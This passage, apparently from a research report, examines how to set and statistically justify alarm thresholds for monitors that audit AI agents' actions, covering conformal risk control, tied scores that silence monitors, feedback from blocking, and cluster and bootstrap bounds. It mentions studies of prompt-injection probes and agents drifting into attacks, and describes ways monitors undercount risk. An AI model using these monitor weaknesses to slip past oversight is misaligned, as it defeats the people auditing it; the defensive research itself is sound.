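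Score quality probably explains part of the disagreement. In the tests by Sadhuka and colleagues, the scores separated successes from failures only moderately well, so combining several could help a good deal. In one of the harmful-text tests, Schirmer and colleagues used a classifier trained for that kind of text, and the single threshold caught almost everything. When they replaced the score in the mathematics test with a weaker one, the model's confidence in its own words, power at a target of about 30% fell from over 0.9 to around 0.5 for every method. A better score may therefore improve detection more than a more elaborate threshold would.

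These results are limited evidence about a 1% audit threshold. Schirmer and colleagues tested targets from 5% to 50%, and Sadhuka and colleagues discuss in detail only their results for targets of 30% to 50%. At an overall target of 40%, e-valuator needs only eight successful trajectories to set a threshold, so Sadhuka and colleagues' finding that a few hundred calibration trajectories are enough doesn't apply to a 1% target.

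Most of these tests also calibrate only on successful trajectories, which leaves out the benign failures that an audit threshold has to cover. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of successful trajectories. If a fifth of benign trajectories are failures and 5% of those exceed the threshold, the monitor will flag 1.8% of benign trajectories. The harmful-text tests label their data by safety instead of success, but the data are conversations and single answers, not records of agents using tools.

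A test closer to agent monitoring gave false-alarm rates above the target. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor to predict agent failures and calibrated it on the maximum score in each trajectory, aiming for an average false-alarm rate of 10%. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, all 18 trained versions exceeded the target, with averages between 10.8% and 13.1% depending on how far ahead the monitor had to predict. But all 18 used the same 718 successful trajectories for calibration and the same 718 for testing, so they aren't 18 independent results. If trajectories are independent, chance alone gives the rate measured with sets of that size a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so even 13.1% is only about two standard deviations above the target.

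### When tied scores silence the monitor

A rule based on ranks needs scores that differ. Huang and colleagues also trained 48 simpler monitors for comparison, each a finite automaton that moves between at most 64 states as the agent acts. Each state has one risk score. At the same 10% target, 25 of the 48 raised no alarms on the test trajectories, including all 12 on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks.

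They trace the cause in detail for another group of automata, which also raised no alarms on WebArena. The calibration set there contained 136 successful trajectories, and the rule allowed at most 12 to score above the threshold. But between 15 and 62 of them had reached the state with the highest risk, and all of these had the same maximum score. A threshold below that score would have flagged too many, so the threshold had to be above it. This kept false alarms within the limit, but only because no trajectory could score high enough to raise an alarm.

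On WebArena, the automata kept at least 90% of the main monitor's performance on a standard measure of ranking risk. The main monitor, a neural network with continuous output, gave at least 135 different maxima for the 136 trajectories, so ties were not a problem for it. When scores do tie, a rounding error can matter. In the first analysis of the 48 automata, the software compared scores with too little precision to distinguish the threshold from the tied score just below it. Several monitors therefore flagged the whole tied group, which inflated both their false-alarm rates and their detection rates.

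Language-model monitors that give whole-number scores could have the same problem. If ten of the 500 benign trajectories peaked at 90 and none scored higher, conformal risk control at a 1% target would set the threshold at 90 and flag only scores above it. Harmful trajectories that peaked at 90 would not be flagged. Averaging several scores for each action would break many of the ties. The team could also flag a random share of the trajectories that peak at 90, but chance would then decide which of them are audited.

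### What the team still has to assume

Using trajectory maxima requires no assumptions about the actions within a trajectory, but it still requires assumptions about the trajectories themselves. Conformal risk control requires the calibration trajectories to be exchangeable with each other and with those the monitor will see in deployment. The proof by Sadhuka and colleagues makes the stronger assumption that successful trajectories are independent draws from one distribution. Both assumptions can fail if the calibration trajectories are repeated runs of the same tasks and deployment brings new tasks.

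Deployment can also differ from the records because conditions have changed. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists changes in the environment, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and sensor drift as possible causes for its robot, and concludes that the guarantee does not strictly hold for deployment data. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* is more optimistic, because its scores on successful runs looked similar for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. That is encouraging for those robots, but similar typical scores don't show that the highest 1% also match.

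Agents are likely to have trouble with longer tasks. The per-trajectory rate can rise steeply with length, so a threshold calibrated on short trajectories carries no guarantee for long ones.

Interventions by the monitor are less of a problem when the threshold is set on whole trajectories. A block comes only after the first flag, so it can't change whether a trajectory is flagged, and the team can calibrate on records from agents that ran without interruption. Those records may not give the right share of flagged actions, because later flags may depend on how the agent reacts to the first.

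The guarantee applies to benign trajectories as a whole, not to each kind. If a tenth of them need administrator commands, the monitor could flag 10% of those and none of the others and still meet a 1% target. A team could set a separate threshold for each kind of work, but each kind would then need at least 299 trajectories for a 1% target at 95% confidence. Five groups of 100 would all be too small. Under conformal risk control, each group could still meet the target, but only if none of its benign trajectories were above its threshold.

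## Can a per-action rate be controlled without assuming independent actions?

A team whose reviewers open every flagged action is better served by a limit on the per-action rate than by a limit on flagged trajectories. It can control that rate while assuming that whole trajectories, rather than single actions, are exchangeable, because it chooses the rate and the exchangeable unit separately.

### The flagged share of each trajectory

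Let Lᵢ(u) be the share of actions in trajectory i that score above the threshold u. A trajectory of 40 actions with four flags has a loss of 0.1. Conformal risk control works for any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold rises, so it can use this share in place of the yes-or-no loss for whole trajectories. With n benign trajectories and a target α, the team picks the lowest threshold for which

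(L₁(u) + … + Lₙ(u) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected share of flagged actions in a new trajectory is then at most α. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives the proof. Suppose the team could see the new trajectory too, and chose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 trajectories was at most α. The new trajectory is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold would be at most α. The team can't see the new loss, so the rule uses the worst value, 1, in its place. This can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold never flags more actions, so the bound still holds. The proof uses one loss curve per trajectory, so the actions within a trajectory can depend on each other in any way.

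Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on medical images, where the loss was the share of an image's tumour pixels that a model missed. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but the rule treated each whole image as one unit. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss on other images was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

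*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) arrives at the same threshold by weighting scores. Each score in a 40-action trajectory gets a fortieth of that trajectory's weight. The paper uses the example of pupils in classrooms, where test results within a class may be correlated but the classes are exchangeable. It also assumes that pupils within a class are exchangeable, so its guarantee holds for any one pupil. An agent's actions have an order, so here the bound applies to an action picked at random from a new trajectory, not to a specific one such as the last.

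### The minimum number of trajectories

Even if no recorded action exceeds the threshold, the left-hand side of the rule is 1/(n + 1). The team therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 trajectories, which is 19 for a 5% target, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With the 500 trajectories of the running example, no finite threshold meets the 0.1% target. A new trajectory has a 1 in 501 chance of containing the highest score of all, and in that case all 40 of its actions could exceed the highest recorded score. Even a threshold at that score could therefore flag an expected 0.2% of actions.

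The threshold that flagged 20 of the 20,000 actions has a loss of 0.1 in each of five trajectories, so its guarantee is (0.5 + 1)/501, or 0.3%. With 2,000 similar trajectories, the rule could meet the 0.1% target with flagged actions in up to ten of them, while the plain method could allow 20. With 10,000 trajectories, the limits would be 90 and 100.

A cap on flags makes the rule less demanding. If the software sends reviewers at most four flags from any 40-action trajectory, the loss can't exceed 0.1, and the rule can add 0.1 instead of 1. The minimum for a 0.1% target falls to 99 trajectories. With 500 trajectories, the team can leave four of its five flagged trajectories above the threshold. Reviewers don't see the fifth and later flags in a harmful trajectory, but the first four already give them reason to open it.

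### ConfGuard

Arunkumar and colleagues built ConfGuard, a maintenance monitor that checks predictions of how many more cycles an engine will last. Each engine's record is a trajectory, and ConfGuard's consecutive windows overlap almost completely, which makes it a difficult test of this method.

An engine's remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. So ConfGuard projects the last few predictions it accepted to the present and scores the new prediction by its distance from their median. The score also rises if the prediction's error range extends below zero. If the score exceeds the threshold, the monitor sends the window to a person and leaves the prediction out of its history.

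Arunkumar and colleagues first set thresholds window by window for a 5% target, using 1,745 windows from ten engines. They then multiplied those thresholds by a factor of at least 1. They chose the factor by conformal risk control on 50 of the 100 test engines, applied it to the other 50, and then swapped the halves. The table gives the share of clean windows that the monitor flagged, over all 10,196 test windows and for the engine at the 90th percentile.

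| Predictions in the history | Set per window: all windows | Set per window: 90th-percentile engine | Set on trajectories: all windows | Set on trajectories: 90th-percentile engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed range) | 5.8% | 12.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 14.0% | 33.4% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 19.4% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 7.6% | 2.7% | 7.6% |

With a history of five predictions, the per-window thresholds flagged almost three times the target share of windows overall. For the engine at the 90th percentile, they flagged a third of the windows. Raising the thresholds by 40% to 44% reduced the overall share to 3.4%. The average over engines, which the guarantee limits, fell from 11.5% to 3.0%. With a history of 30, both halves gave a factor of 1, so the thresholds stayed the same.

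On a second set, 248 engines under six operating conditions, the total fell from 6.6% to 4.5% with a history of ten and stayed at 3.0% with a history of 30. A third data set, from a compressed-air unit on the Porto metro, had only two trajectories, and the method needs at least 19, so the per-window thresholds remained in place and flagged 7.5%. In the first set, 50 engines were also too few for a 1% target, so the calibrated monitor never flagged anything.

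The two methods compared on real engines differ in more than the unit of calibration. The per-window thresholds came from ten engines observed until they failed, while the factor came from 50 engines whose records stopped earlier, like those in the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from calibrating on more engines that resembled the test engines.

Simulated fleets remove part of this difficulty. Arunkumar and colleagues ran the monitor with a history of 30 on 400 new trajectories, ten times for each pattern of prediction error. When every trajectory in calibration and in the test ran to failure, per-window thresholds flagged an average of 9.8% of an engine's windows, and trajectory calibration flagged 3.3%. With trajectory calibration's higher thresholds, an attacker who could alter one window without detection could trigger needless maintenance in 12.3% of healthy windows,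 up from 7.6% with per-window thresholds.

The per-window thresholds did better on records cut off before failure. They averaged between 2.3% and 4.6% across five patterns, including noisy predictions and abrupt wear, although single repetitions reached 7.4%. Trajectory calibration averaged between 2.1% and 3.4%. Its worst repetition reached 5.5%, which a guarantee on the average allows.

In the mismatch case, the calibration engines had errors that varied smoothly, while the test engines had errors that jumped between operating conditions. The monitor flagged 4.0% on average, compared with 2.7% when the calibration engines' errors also jumped, and one repetition reached 6.1%. The average stayed below 5%, but the guarantee doesn't cover this case, and a larger mismatch could have pushed the average above 5%.

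### Noise from correlation and bias from feedback

Correlation alone mostly makes a threshold noisy. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) study forecasters that calibrate on one long record as if its observations were exchangeable. In their simulations, the error rate exceeded its target roughly in proportion to the length of the dependence divided by the length of the record. They prove a bound of this kind for a broad class of series, including those where each prediction uses recent observations.

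Similarly, in the running example, the plain threshold flags about 0.12% of actions on average if every flagged trajectory has four flags. The rate from a single calibration set can be much further from the target, but calibrating on more trajectories reduces both the average error and the error from a single set.

When a monitor's decisions affect its later scores, this feedback causes an error that more records don't remove. Suppose an engine's predicted life drops by 20 cycles when wear sets in and then falls normally, by one cycle per cycle. A monitor that keeps a history of the last five accepted windows, and accepts every window, scores the first three after the drop at 20. By the fourth, most of its history is at the new level, so the score returns to zero. A team that compared these recorded scores with a threshold of 15 would expect three flags. But a monitor running with that threshold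 flags the first window and leaves it out of its history, so it flags the next window for the same reason, and would flag all 40 if 40 windows remained.

Barber and Pananjady's result covers predictors that use past observations, but not ones where the threshold determines which observations they use, as it does in ConfGuard. Scores recorded while the ConfGuard monitor accepted everything therefore don't represent the monitor in use. In the version with no history, the threshold can't affect the scores this way, and the rate was 5.8%, only slightly above the 5% target.

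### Replaying the monitor at each threshold

To measure the loss correctly, the team must run the monitor on each calibration trajectory from an empty history, once for each candidate threshold. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for a grid of factors, including an infinite one at which the monitor never flags.

Replaying can show that a higher threshold produces more flags. Suppose a monitor compares each prediction only with the last one it accepted. One prediction is 20 cycles too low, and all later ones are five cycles too high. At a threshold of 18, the monitor rejects only the low prediction. At 22, it accepts the low prediction. The later predictions are all 25 cycles above that one, so the monitor rejects them all.

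The proof of the guarantee assumes that the loss never rises as the threshold increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property, the expected loss can be close to its maximum, whatever the target. Their remedy, which ConfGuard uses, assigns each trajectory the highest loss it has at the candidate threshold or any higher one. In the example, the loss used for a threshold of 18 would then be the loss measured at 22. This restores the guarantee, but the chosen threshold may be higher than necessary.

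*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) offers an alternative that limits how far the expected loss can exceed the target. The limit depends on how much the result changes when one calibration unit is added or removed. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also bounds the excess. These bounds can be too loose for low targets. With 500 independent trajectories and a grid of 51 thresholds, Angelopoulos's general formula allows an excess of about ten percentage points, so the older remedy is more useful for an audit threshold.

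A language-model monitor has the same kind of feedback if it reads its own earlier verdicts, or if the software removes flagged actions from the record it reads. Replaying 500 trajectories of 40 actions at 50 thresholds would take a million scores, but most are unnecessary because a trajectory's scores are the same at every threshold until the first flag. The team can score everything once with no flags, then replay only the trajectories with a score above the lowest candidate threshold. If a monitor's scores never depend on its flags, no replay is needed.

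### When the agent reacts to a flag

Replay assumes that the agent would have taken the same actions at every threshold. That is reasonable if flags only go to a reviewer's queue, but not if the software blocks an action and the agent responds by trying something else. Stopping the agent raises a related problem because it prevents later attempts. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, scores ten recorded attempts at each case and warns that this doesn't simulate a system that halts at its first alarm. Such a system needs its own evaluation.

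*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the general case in which the threshold changes the data. To apply its procedure to an agent, a team would start with a threshold so high that the monitor blocks nothing and collect benign trajectories. The team would then lower the threshold a little, collect new trajectories, and repeat. At each step, the measured loss must stay below the target even after adding a margin for sampling error and another for the change in the agent's behaviour. The second margin grows with the size of the step, and the team has to assume a limit on how quickly behaviour changes with the threshold. The paper tests the procedure on predictions of credit default, not on agents.

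### Single fields as the unit

A smaller unit makes the minimum easier to reach. In the running example, the rule allows no finite threshold at a 0.1% target when the 500 trajectories are the units. If the 20,000 actions were themselves exchangeable, it would allow 19 flags. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller unit, a single field of a tool call, such as the recipient of an email.

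The method gives each field a role, such as target, credential, command or content, and sets a separate threshold for each role. The purpose is to stop an attacker's text from determining a field the user should control. A single threshold for all fields could hide failures in a rare role. Targets make up about 12% of fields, so if all violations fell on targets, a 1% limit over all fields would permit violations in about 8% of targets.

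The loss is 1 if the monitor allows a field that an attacker has changed, so the method limits missed attacks but not false alarms. In a comparison across six models, the monitor modified or blocked 30.6% of benign fields.

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that several fields with the same role in one episode may be correlated, in which case counting each one overstates the evidence. They suggest keeping one random field per role from each episode, or using the highest loss among the fields with that role. In their data, each episode has at most one attacked field per role, so violations can't cluster within a role. False positives on an agent's actions can cluster, so treating each action as a separate unit is riskier.

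Using separate thresholds also leaves less calibration data for each one. The calibration sets had between 145 and 531 target fields per model, which is enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 credential fields, which is too few. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, so their guarantee applies only to the combined group, not to each type separately.

### What an average over trajectories leaves open

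An expected share of 0.1% could mean that one trajectory in 100 has a tenth of its actions flagged, or that one in 1,000 has all of them flagged. ConfGuard's calibrated monitor with a history of five stayed under its 5% target overall, but for the engine at the 90th percentile it flagged 8.4% of windows. The average also combines all phases of a trajectory, though their rates can differ. With a history of 30, ConfGuard flagged 2.7% of all windows but 8% of a sample from the period after wear had set in, when predictions are noisier.

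Like the average limit on flagged trajectories, this guarantee doesn't hold for every calibration set, and Gao points out that a high-confidence version needs independent units. Calibrating on larger units also doesn't ensure that new data will resemble the calibration data. When Gao calibrated on the highest score over ten attempts at each case, two monitors with a 10% target raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of test cases.

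The bound applies to the average of the per-trajectory rates, not to the pooled rate over all actions, because short and long trajectories count equally. Suppose half of the 500 trajectories have 10 actions, half have 70, and the target is 1%. The rule lets the trajectories' losses add up to 4.01, which permits 280 flags (1.4% of all actions) if they are all in long trajectories but only 40 (0.2%) if they are all in short ones.

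A team that needs to limit the pooled rate can change the loss to the number of flags in a trajectory minus α times its number of actions, and require the expected value to be at most zero. If T is the greatest possible length of a trajectory, the rule becomes

total flags + (1 − α)T ≤ α × total actions.

For the same 500 trajectories, with T = 70, this permits 130 flags, however they are distributed across the trajectories. The limit is stricter when the software allows longer runs. If an agent could take 2,000 actions, a 1% target would require 198,000 recorded actions before any finite threshold qualified.

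## How do cluster-robust errors and block bootstraps move the threshold?

Conformal risk control limits the false-positive rate only on average. A team that wants confidence in the one threshold it has chosen can use an upper confidence bound instead. A 95% upper bound is a number, calculated from the records, that is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of possible calibration sets. The usual procedure has three steps:

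1. List candidate thresholds, such as every score from 50 to 100.
2. For each candidate, count the flags and calculate an upper bound on the false-positive rate.
3. Choose the lowest candidate whose bound is no higher than the target.

Correlation between actions doesn't change the expected flag rate, but it makes the estimate less precise, so the upper bound has to be further above the estimate. With 20 flags in 20,000 actions, the upper bound is 0.15% if the flags are independent and 0.21% if they come in groups of four. The team has to raise the threshold to bring the bound down to the target, which makes the monitor miss more harmful actions.

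The team can apply the same procedure to the share of flagged trajectories. With an exact binomial bound, the procedure gives the order-statistic rule that Sadhuka and colleagues use.

### Twenty flags, twelve, four or none

When flags are rare and independent, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution. After observing k flags, the exact 95% upper bound on the expected number is the value λ that gives a 5% probability of seeing k or fewer flags. A target flag rate of 0.1% allows 20 expected flags in 20,000 actions. The bound is 19.4 for 12 observed flags and 20.7 for 13, so the team can leave up to 12 actions above the threshold.

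A simple adjustment for clustering divides both the number of actions and the number of flags by the design effect. If every flagged trajectory has four flags, the design effect is 4, and the allowance of 20 expected flags becomes five independent flags. The upper bound is 4.7 with one observed cluster and 6.3 with two, so the team can leave only one cluster of four flags above the threshold. If cluster sizes vary widely around four, the design effect could be 7, which reduces the allowance to 2.9. In that case, no threshold qualifies, because the bound is 3.0 even with no flags.

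The table shows how these limits affect detection when flags come in groups of four. The thresholds use the exponential tail from the earlier examples. The last column assumes that the highest scores of harmful trajectories are normally distributed, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Method | Flagged actions allowed | Threshold, on average | Harmful trajectories caught |
|---|---|---|---|
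| Plain quantile | 20 | 74.5 | 71% |
| Bound for independent actions | 12 | 76.8 | 63% |
| Bound with a design effect of 4 | 4 | 80.9 | 46% |
| Bound with a design effect of 7 | No threshold qualifies | None | 0% |

The bound for independent actions reduces detection somewhat but doesn't provide its nominal confidence. If the true rate at some threshold is just above 0.1%, about five flagged trajectories are expected. The threshold passes under this bound if the records contain at most 12 flags, which means at most three flagged trajectories. This happens 26% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. Adjusting the bound for a design effect of 4 lowers the probability to 4%.

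The result for a design effect of 7 partly reflects the approximation. If no trajectory is flagged, the expected number of flagged trajectories is at most 3.0. At an average of four flags each, that makes 12 expected flags, which is well below the limit of 20, whereas multiplying 3.0 by the design effect gives 21. The design effect describes only the variance of the number of flags, not the probability of seeing none. However, the more lenient calculation requires the average number of flags per flagged trajectory, which can't be estimated from records with no flags at that threshold.

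### The cluster-robust variance

A team can also estimate the variance directly from its trajectories, without first choosing a design effect. Let Fᵢ be the number of flags in trajectory i, nᵢ its number of actions, N the total number of actions and p̂ the share of all actions flagged. The cluster-robust variance of p̂ is

(1/N²) × Σ (Fᵢ − p̂nᵢ)².

The term in brackets is the number of flags in a trajectory minus the number expected at the average rate. Its square includes the product of the deviations for every pair of actions in the trajectory. If flags tend to occur together, the sum of these products is positive and raises the variance. Miller writes the same formula as the ordinary variance plus this sum. The formula requires trajectories to be independent, but it allows them to differ in length and makes no assumption about how correlation changes with the distance between actions.

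In the running example, the difference is 3.96 for each of the five flagged trajectories and −0.04 for each of the other 495. The squared differences add up to 79.2, which gives a standard error of 0.044%, compared with 0.022% from the ordinary formula for independent actions. The ratio of the two variances is 3.96, the design effect found earlier from the correlation between flags.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real results from Anthropic's models. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. The corresponding design effects are 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2, so the size of the correction is hard to guess.

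The simplest upper bound assumes the estimate is normally distributed and adds 1.645 standard errors to it. Here that gives 0.17%, below the exact bound of 0.21% when flags come in groups of four. The normal approximation is poor because the number of flagged trajectories is small and its distribution is asymmetric.

### Drawing whole trajectories

The cluster bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling. For one candidate threshold and 500 trajectories, the team takes these steps:

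1. Draw 500 trajectories at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep every action of each drawn trajectory, as many times as the trajectory appears.
3. Calculate the share of these actions above the threshold.
4. Repeat the first three steps at least 1,000 times.
5. Use the 95th percentile of the resulting shares as the upper bound.

Resampling whole trajectories preserves the dependence between the actions within each one, whatever its form. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for the average of many scores, unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. But the threshold is a high percentile, and resampling avoids the need to estimate the density of scores near it.

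The team doesn't need to repeat the whole procedure for every candidate. It can calculate the plain threshold in each resampled set and take the 95th percentile of those thresholds. Both methods give the same answer if they use the same draws, because a resampled set has at most 0.1% of its actions above a score exactly when its own plain threshold is no higher than that score. One limitation is that the bootstrap can never put the threshold above the highest recorded score, because resampled sets contain only recorded scores.

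Biometrics researchers had a similar problem with systems that compare fingerprints or faces. *Error analysis of pattern recognition systems* (Bolle, Ratha and Pankanti, 2004) proposed the subsets bootstrap, which draws subsets of the match scores instead of single scores. For face recognition, a subset contains all the comparisons that involve one person. The method is adapted from the moving blocks bootstrap, which draws blocks of data to account for dependence.

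Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, examined this method for two kinds of error. A false rejection occurs when the system fails to match two images of the same person. Each such comparison belongs to one person only, so the subsets are separate, as trajectories are. A false acceptance occurs when the system matches images of two different people, and that comparison belongs to both people's subsets. With G people and the same number of images of each, the variance of the false-acceptance rate is

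2V / [G(G − 1)] + 4(G − 2)C / [G(G − 1)],

where V is the variance of the average error for one pair of people, and C is the covariance between two pairs that share a person. With 50 people, even if C is only a tenth of V, the second term is almost ten times the first.

In simulations with 50 people and five images of each, Fogliato and colleagues found that the subsets bootstrap, which draws whole clusters, failed to reach 95% coverage for false acceptances at any error rate. Its intervals could make one of two equally accurate systems look worse. Drawing whole clusters is therefore safe only if the clusters are independent. Trajectories that share a task are not, so a monitoring team has to resample by task.

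### Single actions, blocks or trajectories

Resampling single actions with replacement breaks up the clusters, so the number of flags varies as if the flags were independent. In the running example, the 95th percentile is then 28 flags, or 0.14% of actions. If whole trajectories are resampled instead, the 95th percentile is nine flagged trajectories, which contain 36 flags, or 0.18% of actions.

A block bootstrap falls between these methods. It draws runs of b consecutive actions and joins them until the new series is as long as the original. This preserves dependence only between actions in the same block, so how much of the design effect it captures depends on how the flags are spaced. A retry loop might produce four consecutive flags, while a task that periodically needs an administrator command might produce four flags ten steps apart.

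The table gives the design effect that each method would reproduce for these two patterns. The blocks can start at any action in a record of all the trajectories joined end to end.

| Unit drawn | Four consecutive flags | Four flags ten steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blocks of 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Blocks of 10 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Blocks of 20 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Blocks of 40 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
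| Whole trajectories | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Blocks of ten steps capture most of the clustering in the retry loop but none in the pattern where flags are ten steps apart, because no block can contain two of those flags. Short blocks miss the effect of any cause that lasts for a whole trajectory. Even blocks as long as a trajectory don't fully capture it, since most start partway through one trajectory and end in the next. A team with many separate trajectories therefore has little reason to use blocks.

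A two-level bootstrap draws trajectories with replacement, then draws actions with replacement within each one. Fogliato and colleagues tested a version for face recognition, and it also failed to reach the intended coverage for false acceptances. For agent records, the second draw adds variation that the first already includes. A trajectory with four flags would sometimes have two after resampling and sometimes six. This extra variation raises the design effect in the running example from 4 to 4.9.

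### One very long trajectory

Block bootstraps are useful when the records come from one very long run. Suppose a single agent worked for several days and took 20,000 actions. Drawing one trajectory from a set of one reproduces the same records every time, so the cluster bootstrap gives an uncertainty of zero. The cluster-robust formula also gives zero, because the only trajectory's rate equals the average rate.

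If dependence fades with distance, a block bootstrap can use distant parts of the run in place of separate trajectories. The blocks have to be much longer than the range of the dependence but short enough that there are many of them. When scores follow an autoregression with coefficient 0.8, the true design effect for their average is 9 in a long run. Blocks of 10 actions would give a design effect of 5.4, blocks of 40 would give 8.0, and blocks of 200 would give 8.8.

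Longer blocks reduce this bias but make the estimate noisier. A run of 20,000 actions contains 100 separate blocks of 200, which gives the variance estimate a standard error of about 14%. It contains only 20 blocks of 1,000, which raises the standard error to about 32%. In this example, going from 200 to 1,000 more than doubles the noise to remove a remaining bias of about 2%. A team can try several lengths and look for a range in which the estimated variance stops rising.

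A block bootstrap on a single run can't measure the effect of a cause that lasts for the whole run, whatever the block length. If the agent had administrator rights throughout, the run doesn't show how often the monitor would flag an agent without them. The bootstrap also assumes that all parts of the run are interchangeable, which is wrong if the agent spent the first day reading files and the second running commands. The team needs more runs to address these problems.

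### Trajectory resampling in monitor studies

Some recent studies of agent monitors resample whole trajectories. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examines a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The probe is meant to flag steps at which someone has planted instructions in a web-browsing agent's input. The test set had 20 trajectories, with about 200 clean steps and 20 altered ones. For each of 1,000 replicates, the researchers drew 20 trajectories with replacement, kept all their steps and recalculated the results without retraining the probe.

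Li and colleagues' main measure is the AUC, the probability that a random altered step scores higher than a random clean one. It was 0.998 (95% interval 0.991 to 1.000) for instructions in a visible banner and 0.771 (0.630 to 0.902) for instructions in a tool's output. At the threshold that catches 95% of altered steps, the false-positive rate for banners was 0.5% (0 to 2.3%). Li and colleagues point out that the intervals cover only uncertainty from the choice of test trajectories, not from training the probe, writing the attack templates or choosing which checks to run.

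*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) used the same method for nine scores that judge an agent's steps one at a time. It resampled whole trajectories 1,000 times from a set of 216, which averaged 4.9 steps each. The best score had an AUC of 0.735, with an interval from 0.680 to 0.788. Half of the trajectories were benign, and each benign one shared its task and opening steps with one that drifted into an attack. Resampling trajectories separately would not account for the dependence within these pairs.

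In both studies, the researchers used bootstrap intervals to describe how precisely they had measured performance, not to choose a threshold. He et al. derived their monitor's alarm thresholds from a single sensitivity setting, fixed before the evaluation. In a separate test of blocking, Li et al. set thresholds at which the probe flagged between 1% and 20% of clean steps in 12 validation trajectories, and made no allowance for sampling error.

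Those 12 trajectories contain only about 110 steps, so a threshold set to flag 1% of steps would flag about one. Even a threshold that flagged none of the 12 trajectories could still flag up to 22% of benign trajectories in general, at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues draw no conclusions from the blocking test, but their reason is that the agent rarely wrote its actions in the required format.

### Why the bootstrap fails for rare flags

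A team could use the method from these studies to choose a threshold, but it works badly when few trajectories have flags. The table compares four 95% upper confidence bounds on the expected number of flagged trajectories among 500.

| Flagged trajectories observed | Exact bound | Percentile bootstrap | Normal bound with cluster-robust error | Wilson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5 | 9 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
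| 2 | 6.3 | 5 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 3 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |

The bootstrap treats the records as if they were the whole population. If the team was lucky and recorded only one flagged trajectory when it should have expected five, the resampled sets will also contain about one on average. The estimated rate and its estimated uncertainty will then both be too low. If the records contain no flagged trajectories, every resampled set will have none, and the bound will be zero. More replicates don't help, because they are all drawn from the same records.

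A 1% target allows an expected count of at most five flagged trajectories. The bootstrap therefore lets the team leave two calibration trajectories above the threshold, while the exact rule allows one. At a true rate of 1%, 12% of calibration sets have two or fewer trajectories above the threshold, so the bootstrap's nominal 95% bound has only about 88% confidence. For actions, with a 0.1% target and flags that occur in groups of four, the bootstrap likewise allows eight flags instead of four.

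In the main evaluation by He and colleagues, the GPT-4o version of the monitor raised no alarm on any of 80 benign trajectories. Resampling these trajectories would give an upper bound of zero for the false-alarm rate, but the exact upper bound is 3.7% if the trajectories are independent. Li and colleagues warn about the same problem in their own results, some of which have an AUC of 1.000 with an interval from 1.000 to 1.000. They explain that such an interval reflects a lack of variation within the test set and doesn't mean that there is no uncertainty.

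In simulations by Fogliato and colleagues, the intervals from every bootstrap they tested contained the true false-rejection rate far too rarely when that rate was close to zero. This result is relevant to trajectories because each person's comparisons form a separate cluster, as a trajectory's actions do. Only the Wilson interval with a variance adjusted for dependence kept close to 95% coverage throughout.

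A Wilson interval contains the true rates under which the observed rate would not be surprising, given a standard error calculated from each candidate true rate. This standard error doesn't fall to zero when the observed rate does, so the upper bound stays above zero. Multiplying the variance by the design effect adjusts the interval for clustering. For the 20 flags in the running example, this gives an upper bound of about 0.20%, close to the exact 0.21%. The adjustment still requires a design effect, which the team can't estimate from records without flags.

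### Corrections for few clusters

Cluster-robust errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. For k clusters, the usual correction multiplies the variance by k/(k − 1) and replaces the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution that has k − 1 degrees of freedom. This widens the margin above the estimate by about 8% with 20 trajectories, but makes almost no difference with 500.

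This correction uses the total number of trajectories, but when flags are rare, the precision of the variance estimate depends mainly on the number of flagged trajectories. In the running example, five of the 500 trajectories contribute 99% of the sum in the cluster-robust variance, so the estimated variance changes in proportion to the number flagged, which varies by chance. With five expected, the variance estimate has a relative standard error of about 45%, which a correction based on 500 clusters doesn't account for.

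A rare loop causes a larger error. In the earlier example with a design effect of 13, four trajectories have one flag each and a retry loop has 16. If a calibration set of 500 trajectories contains one such loop on average, 37% of sets will contain none. A team with one of those sets might see four flags in four trajectories and estimate a design effect of 1. No formula based on the recorded flags can correct for loops that are missing from the data.

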